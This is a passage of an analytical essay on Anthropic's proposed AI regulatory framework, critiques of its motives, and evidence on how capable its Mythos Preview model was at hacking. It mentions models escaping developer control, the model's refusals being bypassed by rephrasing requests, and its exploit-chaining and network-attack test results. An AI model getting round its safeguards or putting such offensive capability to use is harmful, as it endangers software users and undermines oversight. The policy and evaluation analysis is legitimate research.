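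OpenAI's proposal has the opposite weakness. Khan explained that CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them, and that a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. Rasser proposed combining the two powers, with a 30-day review before release and a 72-hour emergency review for urgent threats. Rasser's remedies would range from a patch and monitoring, for a narrow weakness in a model's safeguards, to an emergency order. Anthropic's list has fewer intermediate steps, although a court could perhaps use restrictions on access in a similar way.

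### Models used only inside a company

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the blocking power might not cover models that a company uses only internally. Such a model could still be dangerous, because someone might steal it or the company might lose control of it while using it for AI research.

The framework partly covers internal models. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use. Risk reports must cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, and the evaluator has access to the most capable models. Anthropic uses the phrase "internal deployments" elsewhere in the document, so a court could reasonably read "as deployed" to include internal use.

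But Anthropic does not define deployment, and a company could argue for a narrower meaning. It would not have to publish a system card before using a new model internally, and might not mention the model in a risk report for up to six months. Even if the agency acted, a ban on deploying further models might not stop the company from using a model it already had. Only restricting usage, the remedy for extreme cases, would clearly cover internal use. Greenblatt therefore identifies a real uncertainty, which Congress could remove by defining deployment to include internal use.

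### A worked example: Mythos Preview and Fable 5

The following example is the author's, not Anthropic's. It assumes that Congress enacted the framework in mid-2025 with the blocking power and all three limits, that both models exceed the computing threshold, and that Anthropic published its previous risk report on 1 April 2026.

| | Claude Mythos Preview (7 April, selected organisations) | Claude Fable 5 (9 June, general release) |
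|---|---|---|
| System card | Not due, because the public had no access | Probably due on release |
| Risk report | Due by 1 October | Due by 1 October |
| Independent evaluation | Evaluator has access to the model and reviews the risk report | Same, and the evaluator also sees the full system card |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovering an incident, such as theft of the weights | Same |
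| Security | Duties for Anthropic, and for partners whose privileged access someone could misuse | Duties for Anthropic |
| Restrictions on use | Unlikely while only vetted defenders have access | Possible if the evaluator finds the safeguards inadequate |

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, yet under the framework it could have given the model to its partners without publishing anything about it for nearly six months. Finding thousands of vulnerabilities would not count as a critical safety incident, because nobody had been harmed and nobody had stolen or lost control of the model. The security duties would be more useful, because partners with privileged access would have to protect the model in proportion to the damage a thief could do.

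The framework may not have required a system card for Fable 5. The model surpassed Anthropic's earlier public ones, but the framework compares a new model with every model the company has deployed, including Mythos Preview, whose cyber abilities are about the same. Unless Fable 5 was materially more capable in another risk area, the requirement would depend on whether it had weaker safeguards. Releasing Fable 5 to the public after restricting Mythos Preview to vetted defenders probably counts as weaker protection, but a company could argue that Fable 5's classifiers made it safer. Anthropic did publish a system card. Congress could ensure that other companies do so by changing the framework to compare new models only with those already on general release.

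Suppose someone then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rasser, the June order reportedly came about because Amazon's security researchers found such a weakness and the company's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Under the framework, an agency could not restrict Fable 5 based on that report alone. The evaluator or Anthropic would first have to conclude that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency would then have to go to court, or impose a temporary measure if the danger was imminent. This would protect a developer from an unproven complaint, but if the complaint was correct, the public could keep using a dangerous model in the meantime.

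### Preemption of state laws

Anthropic says Congress should not override state AI laws unless it enacts a federal system at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, federal law should replace state rules only on the functions it takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk and licensing evaluators. Courts should resolve doubtful cases in favour of the states, and complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals that shares its title with Amodei's essay, Anthropic said preemption should be "surgical" and leave matters such as child safety and consumer protection to the states. The Next Web described this as a direct challenge to the White House, which wanted to block state AI laws.

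The condition is hard to apply because Anthropic presents the blocking power as optional. If Congress passed every duty in the framework but gave no agency the power to block a model, supporters could say Congress had chosen a lighter option, while opponents could say it had left out the strongest measure.

Khan raised a timing problem with OpenAI's proposal that also affects Anthropic's. If Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, companies may face no effective rules in the meantime. Anthropic's condition would be met once Congress enacted a strong system, even if the system wasn't running yet. The independent evaluator would not have to start work until six months later, and probably could not do the job fully by then. Congress could avoid the gap by delaying preemption until qualified evaluators were in place.

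### The October draft bill

In October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals. Several of its details match the framework, including requirements that independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reported that a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, which matches the framework's option of court enforcement.

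But the draft bill makes it harder to block a model. The government could act only against a foreseeable and *imminent* risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. In the framework, imminence matters only for emergency measures and faster lawsuits. A model that could help attackers within a year might pose a significant risk without posing an imminent one. The draft also limits the sources of danger to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, so automated research is no longer a separate ground for action. The draft is clearer than the framework in covering a model's "release or use", which would make Greenblatt's objection easier to answer.

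The draft would also preempt some state laws. This is hard to reconcile with the framework, which allows preemption only in return for rules at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures.

AI safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then promised changes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it and that his team had gone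 beyond its task. In October, however, Anthropic's spokesperson had called the bill's contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

### Cyber resilience measures

Part 2 of the framework deals more directly with the danger Anthropic described in July. Most of its cyber measures address a problem that Mythos Preview exposed or made worse.

| Proposed measure | Problem |
|---|---|
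| Pay for maintenance, security audits and AI-assisted repair of open-source and older software | A flaw in OpenBSD went unnoticed for 27 years |
| Enable the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported vulnerabilities, each in under seven days, and reconsider disclosure deadlines | AI can find flaws faster than people can process them, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw during the usual 90-day wait |
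| Set binding patching schedules for critical infrastructure, and fund AI tools that write and check patches | A patch protects only those who install it |
| Provide engineers and shared security services to water utilities, regional hospitals, school districts and rural electricity cooperatives | Small operators lack the staff to deal with a surge of patches |
| Replace systems that can no longer receive security updates | Finding a flaw in these systems helps attackers more than defenders |
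| Isolate parts of networks from one another, and use AI to repair breaches within hours | Mythos Preview's Linux exploit turned an ordinary user account into complete control of a machine |
| Track the cyber abilities of new models and warn infrastructure operators when they cross a threshold | The public learned about Mythos Preview's abilities from the company that built it |
| Help developers build safeguards, such as user verification, so that more defenders can use powerful models | Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release partly because adequate safeguards did not exist |

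Anthropic also proposes a reserve of specialised equipment for electricity and water operators, in case an attack destroys hardware that takes a long time to replace.

Some evidence suggests that defenders can benefit quickly. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reported that developers of the Firefox web browser used Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Firefox has a professional development team, but a rural water utility may have nobody to install security updates, so the framework's support for small operators is at least as important as its funding for finding more flaws.

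These measures would help against attackers using any model, including one from a foreign developer or a company too small for the rules in Part 1. They also don't depend on the blocking power, so someone who opposes a new regulator could still support them. The main difficulties are cost and time. Anthropic gives no overall budget. It acknowledges that the most important resilience investments take years, but it expected other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months.

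### Chip exports and distillation

The framework would do little about models built in China, which the July statement addresses through export controls and action against distillation. The details are in *2028*, a paper from May. Anthropic argues there that computing power is the most important ingredient in advanced AI and that US controls on chip sales have held Chinese developers back. It wants the government to close three loopholes:

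- smuggling of advanced chips into China;
- Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, which current law allows because it covers the sale of chips and not remote access to them;
- gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

It also asks for larger enforcement budgets. Amodei's essay supports two bills then before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

Anthropic says that Chinese developers distill American models by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts, collecting the models' outputs and training their own models on them. It wants Congress to clarify that this is illegal, which suggests that current law is uncertain. It also wants American companies to be able to share information about these attacks with each other and the government. The framework contains a narrower version of this request, a channel for developers to report the attacks.

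In support of these policies, Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before defenders had anything comparable. Anthropic believes the US could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing the loopholes and stopping distillation.

One objection is that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Anthropic replies that there is little evidence that China is catching up, and cites an analysis predicting that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Yet the paper estimates that American models were "at least several months" ahead, which is a small lead given the difference in chips. Anthropic attributes the narrow gap to smuggling, remote access and distillation. If Chinese developers' own research explains more of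 it than Anthropic thinks, closing the loopholes would gain defenders less time than the company predicts.

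## The case that the security argument serves Anthropic

Critics make three charges against Anthropic, any one of which could be true without the others. They accuse it of regulatory capture, using the dangers of AI to obtain rules that burden its competitors. They also say that its alarming findings serve as advertising, and that it is hypocritical to warn about powerful models while building stronger ones.

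### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025, about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He was responding to an essay by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, which called AI a "real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. Sacks said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

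The economic argument behind the charge is that much of the cost of following a rule, such as lawyers and safety testers, is about the same for a small company as for a large one. A rich company can therefore gain by supporting a strict rule that it can easily afford and its competitors can't.

*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, September 2026) reported that some members of Congress saw the company's campaign, including its donations, as a disguised power grab. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat who has helped negotiate cybersecurity agreements, told Earle: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

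Sacks returned to the subject in August, after leaving his White House post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, traced the new dispute to *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said on the show that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". An Anthropic executive called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker's account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what the company wants, but Sacks's objection doesn't depend on it. He thinks advanced AI is too powerful to leave in a few hands, and that strict rules would concentrate it because only Anthropic could easily comply.

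Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. He said Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading AI companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. He had made a similar point in October 2025 about SB 53, California's transparency law. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, he said Anthropic had not supported the bill until it exempted all but the biggest developers. In its February statement, Anthropic also argued that good AI policy would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself.

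The exemptions answer the claim about start-ups well, since SB 53 requires only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety protocols. The point about scrutiny is less convincing. Anthropic would face more of it, but could still benefit if other companies found it harder to bear.

404 Media noted that many of the AI industry's fiercest critics would agree with Sacks. But it found the argument less compelling coming from him and Elon Musk, who had influenced AI policy by working directly for the president. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, so people on both sides of the dispute have money at stake.

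### The case for lighter national rules

Leading the Future's case for light regulation and a single national standard would still need an answer if Anthropic's motives were entirely pure.

AI companies generally sell the same model in every state. If states set different rules, a developer has to follow the strictest of them or keep track of dozens of laws, and a small company has fewer people to do either. One large state can end up setting the rules for the whole country, including people who cannot vote there.

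Amodei has since confirmed that Anthropic worked hard to spread state laws. In December 2026 he wrote that, after SB 53, the company had pushed for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案*. He believed it had also played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which he considers the strongest in the country. So Sacks was right that Anthropic was a major force behind state regulation, but it is harder to establish whether it was the main one.

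Sacks also argues that regulation would cause delays. In August he said that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for long waits. He argued that models would queue for testing and approval, and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not impose the same constraints on itself. A queue is a real risk because CAISI has so few staff, and a model that waits several months may be out of date by the time it goes on sale.

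However, the objection applies more to Amodei's comparison with aircraft certification than to the Advanced AI Framework, under which an agency would usually act only after a release. Delay would mainly affect a company that had broken a rule and could not deploy another model until it fixed the problem.

Kahn replied to Sacks that regulated industries can be competitive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, although Kahn accepted that big chains probably find it easier to comply. He also pointed out that China has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and identifying AI-generated content. Those rules have little to do with testing models for dangerous abilities, so Kahn only partly answered Sacks's point about China.

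Both sides favor a single federal standard. Clark said in October 2025 that Anthropic would prefer one and had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. They disagree about whether states should regulate AI in the meantime. Anthropic opposed a 2025 proposal to stop states from doing so for ten years. Such a ban would be reckless without a federal law to replace the state laws if serious harm is likely within a few years, but state laws impose costs now for little benefit if harm is unlikely or distant.

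### Marketing by fear

Anthropic often publishes alarming findings when it launches a product. It announced Mythos Preview's findings on the day it introduced the model, and published the Advanced AI Framework the day after it released Fable 5. When a company says its model is too dangerous for general sale, customers also learn that it is very capable, and investors may reach the same conclusion.

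Critics who otherwise have little in common make this argument. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says Anthropic has used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She thinks its focus on future catastrophes distracts from harms AI already causes, such as ordinary chatbot errors. From the right, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI. This suggests that some of the warnings are less independent than they look, but it does not show that Anthropic wrote them. People who already fear AI also have an obvious reason to fund groups that share their view.

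Sacks conceded in April 2026 that the cyber findings about Mythos Preview looked real. He had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier and had no reason to do it a favour, which makes the concession more credible. Accurate findings can still be good advertising, so the concession doesn't refute the marketing charge, but it does make it much less serious. If the danger is real, the public needs to hear about it even if Anthropic gains from the publicity.

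The timing of Anthropic's announcements proves little either way. A developer learns what a model can do by testing it before launch, so a company with no interest in publicity would publish its findings at about the same time. It would probably use less dramatic language, but nobody can measure how much marketing influenced Anthropic's wording.

Baker made almost the opposite complaint in August. He argued that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, encouraged opposition to new data centres and put American leadership at risk. He wanted Amodei to present a more positive image. If Baker is right, fear is bad marketing for the industry. It could still help Anthropic against its competitors, because its business customers may value a careful supplier even as the public becomes more hostile to AI.

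Amodei denied that warnings by AI leaders were the main cause of the public's distrust. He said critics should complain instead that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He did not think a "glitzy marketing campaign" would win the public back.

The July statement does not name Fable 5, the model on sale. If Anthropic had mainly been trying to sell a model, it would surely have named that one.

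### Hypocrisy and the dropped commitments to pause

According to PYMNTS, the Wall Street Journal's report on the second gift included the charge that Amodei is a hypocrite for warning about AI while continuing to improve Anthropic's models. Anthropic usually responds that dangerous AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have careful companies among the leaders. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a spokesperson said the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and show that caution can succeed commercially.

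For more than two years Anthropic could support that defence with a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted voluntarily in September 2023, set out the safeguards its models would need as they became more capable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

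Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026, twelve days after its first gift to Public First Action and six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy because tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

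Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It has promised to stay in line with some of the stricter measures if it is confident that its competitors are doing the same. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

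The argument is coherent, but any leading developer could use it. OpenAI and Google would point to Anthropic, among other competitors, if they were explaining why they could not pause. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before anything had forced it to choose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticizes the company, gave it some credit for this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that breaking a commitment openly was better than breaking it silently later.

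The change also strengthens the case for the rules Anthropic now wants. If no company will pause alone, only a government can make them all stop. That gives Anthropic a better reply to the charge of hypocrisy than its talk of a race to the top, as long as it really supports a law strong enough to stop a dangerous model.

#### The November statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses "safety branding" to attract investors and employees, and has weakened its pledges while lobbying for "self-serving regulation". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center objected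 in its own announcement that Anthropic was warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. The Center also cited the dropped commitments to pause and said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart. Others disagree with each other about what should happen next. Nate Soares runs an institute that has long warned about superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They can all sign a sentence about self-serving regulation because it doesn't specify whether the regulation is too strict or too weak. The statement is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it doesn't help Congress decide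 which rules to pass.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported his view that both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

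Other companies across the industry have also retreated, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described in July. But Anthropic relies more than its competitors on a reputation for caution, so its retreat needs more explanation.

### Who would pay for the rules

Regulatory capture is the easiest of the three charges to test, because if it is true, the rules Anthropic requests should burden its competitors more than Anthropic itself. Whether they would depends on the request.

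| Request | Who would bear the cost | Possible benefit to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports | All covered developers, including Anthropic | Competitors must do work that Anthropic already does |
| Independent evaluation and a power to block models | All covered developers, especially those just above the size thresholds | Outside confirmation that its models are safe |
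| Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Chinese developers, and companies that sell to them | Weaker foreign competition |
| Action against distillation | Developers that train on the outputs of American models | Protection from cheaper imitations of Claude |
| Public funding for cyber defence | Taxpayers | More customers for AI security tools |

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta, Anthropic's largest American competitors, all have large resources or rich backers, so they could afford the safety duties and stay in the market. They would probably welcome the framework if it protected all large AI companies, but OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported in December that Amodei's proposals had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Competitors may only want lighter rules, but their opposition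 makes a conspiracy among the incumbents unlikely.

Anthropic would have less extra work to do than its competitors. Its February policy already committed it to publishing risk reports every three to six months, at least as often as the framework would require, and to outside review in some circumstances. A law would make competitors pay for precautions that Anthropic had chosen to pay for, removing a disadvantage it had created for itself. That would benefit the company, but people who sincerely think everyone should take these precautions would be expected to support such a law too.

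The burden would be greatest for a company that had just grown large enough to be covered. In August Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was $65 billion, according to Kahn. If compliance cost every covered developer a hypothetical $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 10%. Congress could reduce the difference by phasing in the duties as companies grow.

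Open-weight models are a harder problem because their developers publish the weights, so anyone can run or modify them. The developers cannot later withdraw the models or make users keep the safeguards, so an evaluator might find one dangerous when a similar closed model would pass. Responding to a critical safety report, the French company Mistral, which releases open-weight models, told Axios that it saw a risk in "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe". Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while addressing their specific risks. It is unclear how much room those rules would leave for one as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

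The requests on chips and distillation fit the charge of regulatory capture best. They would place almost no burden on Anthropic and would directly hurt its competitors, and no size threshold limits their effect. Anthropic gives a national security reason for both, which may well be correct. But its claim that its proposals mean more scrutiny of itself is true only of the safety duties.

### How the requests changed before and after Mythos

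Anthropic tried to shape AI laws long before Mythos. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed. Amodei recalled in December 2026 that he had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral. 华尔街见闻 reported that he drafted several alternative versions of the bill's structure, wrote most of the letter that proposed amendments, and phoned the governor. A supporter of a strong law could see this as rescuing the bill or as watering it down.

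On 24 February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause, Anthropic also set a goal of publishing a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risk increases. So before the public knew about Mythos Preview, Anthropic already planned to ask for more than transparency. This weakens any claim that Mythos made Anthropic want tougher rules, as well as the suspicion that Anthropic started to demand regulation only once it had a uniquely powerful model to protect.

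After Mythos, Anthropic's requests grew to include compulsory independent evaluation and a power to block models. A simple theory of regulatory capture can explain part of this, since compulsory evaluation would raise competitors' costs. It explains the blocking power less well, because an administration hostile to Anthropic could use that power against the company.

By contrast, Hashim found that the draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress in the autumn set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bot Mutiny reported that AI companies could pay them. A court deciding whether to block a model would not have to defer to the government or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The Commerce Department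 could never set standards for what counts as safe.

These terms would help every large AI company, so they are poorly suited to hurting competitors. But they do suggest a different kind of self-interest. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that Anthropic worried more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules against everyone. The company had reason to worry after the June export controls and its dispute with the Pentagon.

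Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected this explanation because lawmakers treat a draft as a statement of what its sponsor wants. In December Amodei took responsibility for the mistakes, saying that the preemption clause was too broad and that he would have read every word of a serious bill twice. His explanation may be true, but it means Anthropic took less care over the legal text of its proposals than over the essay promoting them.

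### What the evidence shows about motive

Evidence about costs and timing can show that Anthropic would benefit from a rule, but not that Anthropic asked for the rule because of the benefit. Almost any policy that a successful AI company sincerely supports will suit it in some way, partly because it will already have arranged its business around its beliefs.

In his December post, Amodei returned to the February argument about well-funded opponents. He described Anthropic's work in 2025 and 2026, which included funding a counterweight to Leading the Future, as a fight against an anti-regulation coalition. That motive is compatible with a real fear of Mythos-class models. Campaign Legal Center campaigns for stricter limits on money in politics. Its 2026 study *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* counts Anthropic among a small set of AI donors with a clear interest in how governments regulate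 them, and compares their methods to those of the cryptocurrency industry.

Anthropic's decisions when safety and profit conflict are better evidence of its motives than its statements. It gave up sales when it kept Mythos Preview off the general market, although it gained publicity and released a public model of the same class two months later. It dropped its commitments to pause when keeping them might have let competitors overtake it. Its draft bill would have protected it from the kind of government action that had just cost it more than two weeks of sales. This pattern suggests that Anthropic will give up some sales for safety but will not risk its place among the leaders.

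Anthropic's founders may see no conflict in that. According to Nolan, they left OpenAI largely because they did not trust its leaders with such a powerful technology. People who think they are the most responsible developers will naturally think the world is safer if they stay ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the real danger is a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". If he is right, Anthropic's sincerity offers little protection, and it should not choose or pay the independent evaluators it proposes.

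## How dangerous Mythos was

Testers outside Anthropic have confirmed that Mythos Preview was a real advance in hacking ability, most clearly in building exploits. In its July statement, however, Anthropic cited the vulnerabilities the model had found, and it is harder to say how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding them.

An attacker needs to be able to both find flaws and exploit them. Defenders gain most from finding flaws, because they can fix a flaw without exploiting it, although a working exploit helps them decide which flaws to fix first.

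### The open-source count

Anthropic published its most detailed figures on 22 May. It had spent several months using Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic reported how many findings had reached each stage of checking and repair:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
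| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| High or critical, and reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The first two rows are the model's own estimates. Six independent security firms checked most of the 1,752, and Anthropic checked a few. They rejected 165 as false alarms and judged 493 to be real but less serious than the model had estimated. The 530 reports include findings that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its findings directly.

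To estimate the total, Anthropic assumed that the unchecked findings would be confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones. Multiplying 6,202 by 62.4% gives about 3,870, which the company described as nearly 3,900. It did not explain how it chose which findings to check first. If reviewers began with the most convincing ones, the true total is lower. But even if the 4,450 unchecked findings were confirmed only half as often, the total would be about 2,500 serious vulnerabilities, so "thousands" would still be accurate.

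Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog Flyingpenguin, criticized the figure of 23,019 findings. He pointed out that people had checked only about 8% of them, and that the 90.6% rate applies only to the checked ones. He is right that 23,019 is not a count of real vulnerabilities, but Anthropic labeled it an estimate and based its projection on the smaller figure of 6,202.

Anthropic gave the example of a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library known for its security and used by billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The attacker could then run a fake bank website that looked genuine to customers. A patch is now available.

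### Why slow patching matters more

Maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious bugs reported to them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low figure. Many of the reports were still within the usual 90-day wait. Some maintainers fix bugs without announcing it, so the count probably misses some patches. Maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. A serious bug took two weeks on average to patch, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities.

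Ottenheimer asked why Anthropic did not attach a finished patch to each report. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company and Glasswing partner, had let the model write patches for its own code. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026) reports that a few of these patches fixed the original bug but broke something else. Maintainers would therefore still have to test each patch, which takes time.

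Companies can fix vulnerabilities faster when they own the code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

The patching figures matter more to Anthropic's policy argument than the number of flaws, because the speed of patching determines how long attackers have to exploit a flaw. The flaws were in the software before Mythos Preview made them easier to find, and another developer's model could find many of the same ones. A hostile group with a comparable model could have weeks or months to attack before maintainers fix the flaws and users install the patches.

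This supports Anthropic's claim that governments need to start early, since training maintainers and helping small organisations install updates takes longer than scanning code. It gives less direct support for a power to block models, because blocking a release could give defenders more time but wouldn't fix the flaws.

Large software makers have since sped up, and by September they had been issuing patches at record rates for months (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Those figures don't show whether small volunteer projects have caught up, or how many users have installed the patches.

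### What Glasswing partners found

Using Mythos, most of Anthropic's roughly 50 partners each found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities in their own software within a month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

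Rob Wiblin, who hosts *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, concluded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that Mythos Preview and a new harness, the software that directs a model through a task, had both made a large difference to the number of security bugs Mozilla fixed. He estimated that Firefox's developers fixed about 25 a month in 2025 and about 65 a month in February and March 2026, when they were using Opus 4.6 with the new harness. They fixed 423 in April, after they began using Mythos Preview.

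Cloudflare made a more direct comparison by running Mythos Preview and other models through the same harness. The other models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs", but generally stopped before establishing whether anyone could exploit them. Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious exploit and test it, which also reduced false alarms because a working exploit proves that a bug is real.

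Partners had reasons to rate Mythos's abilities highly. Anthropic gave them early access and subsidised usage, and Cloudflare sells protection against the attacks it warned about. But Cloudflare also reported that Mythos Preview sometimes refused legitimate security work, then agreed to the same task when someone rephrased the request. The company concluded that these refusals were too inconsistent to protect the public on their own, which fits Anthropic's reason for withholding the model.

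### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. Some were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

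These tasks test individual skills, but a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also used a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. On this range, called The Last Ones, the attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI limited the amount of computing in each attempt, and the model was still improving as it approached the limit, so an attacker who used more computing might do better.

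In other ways, the test was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, and no defenders or defensive software tried to stop it. Setting off security alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

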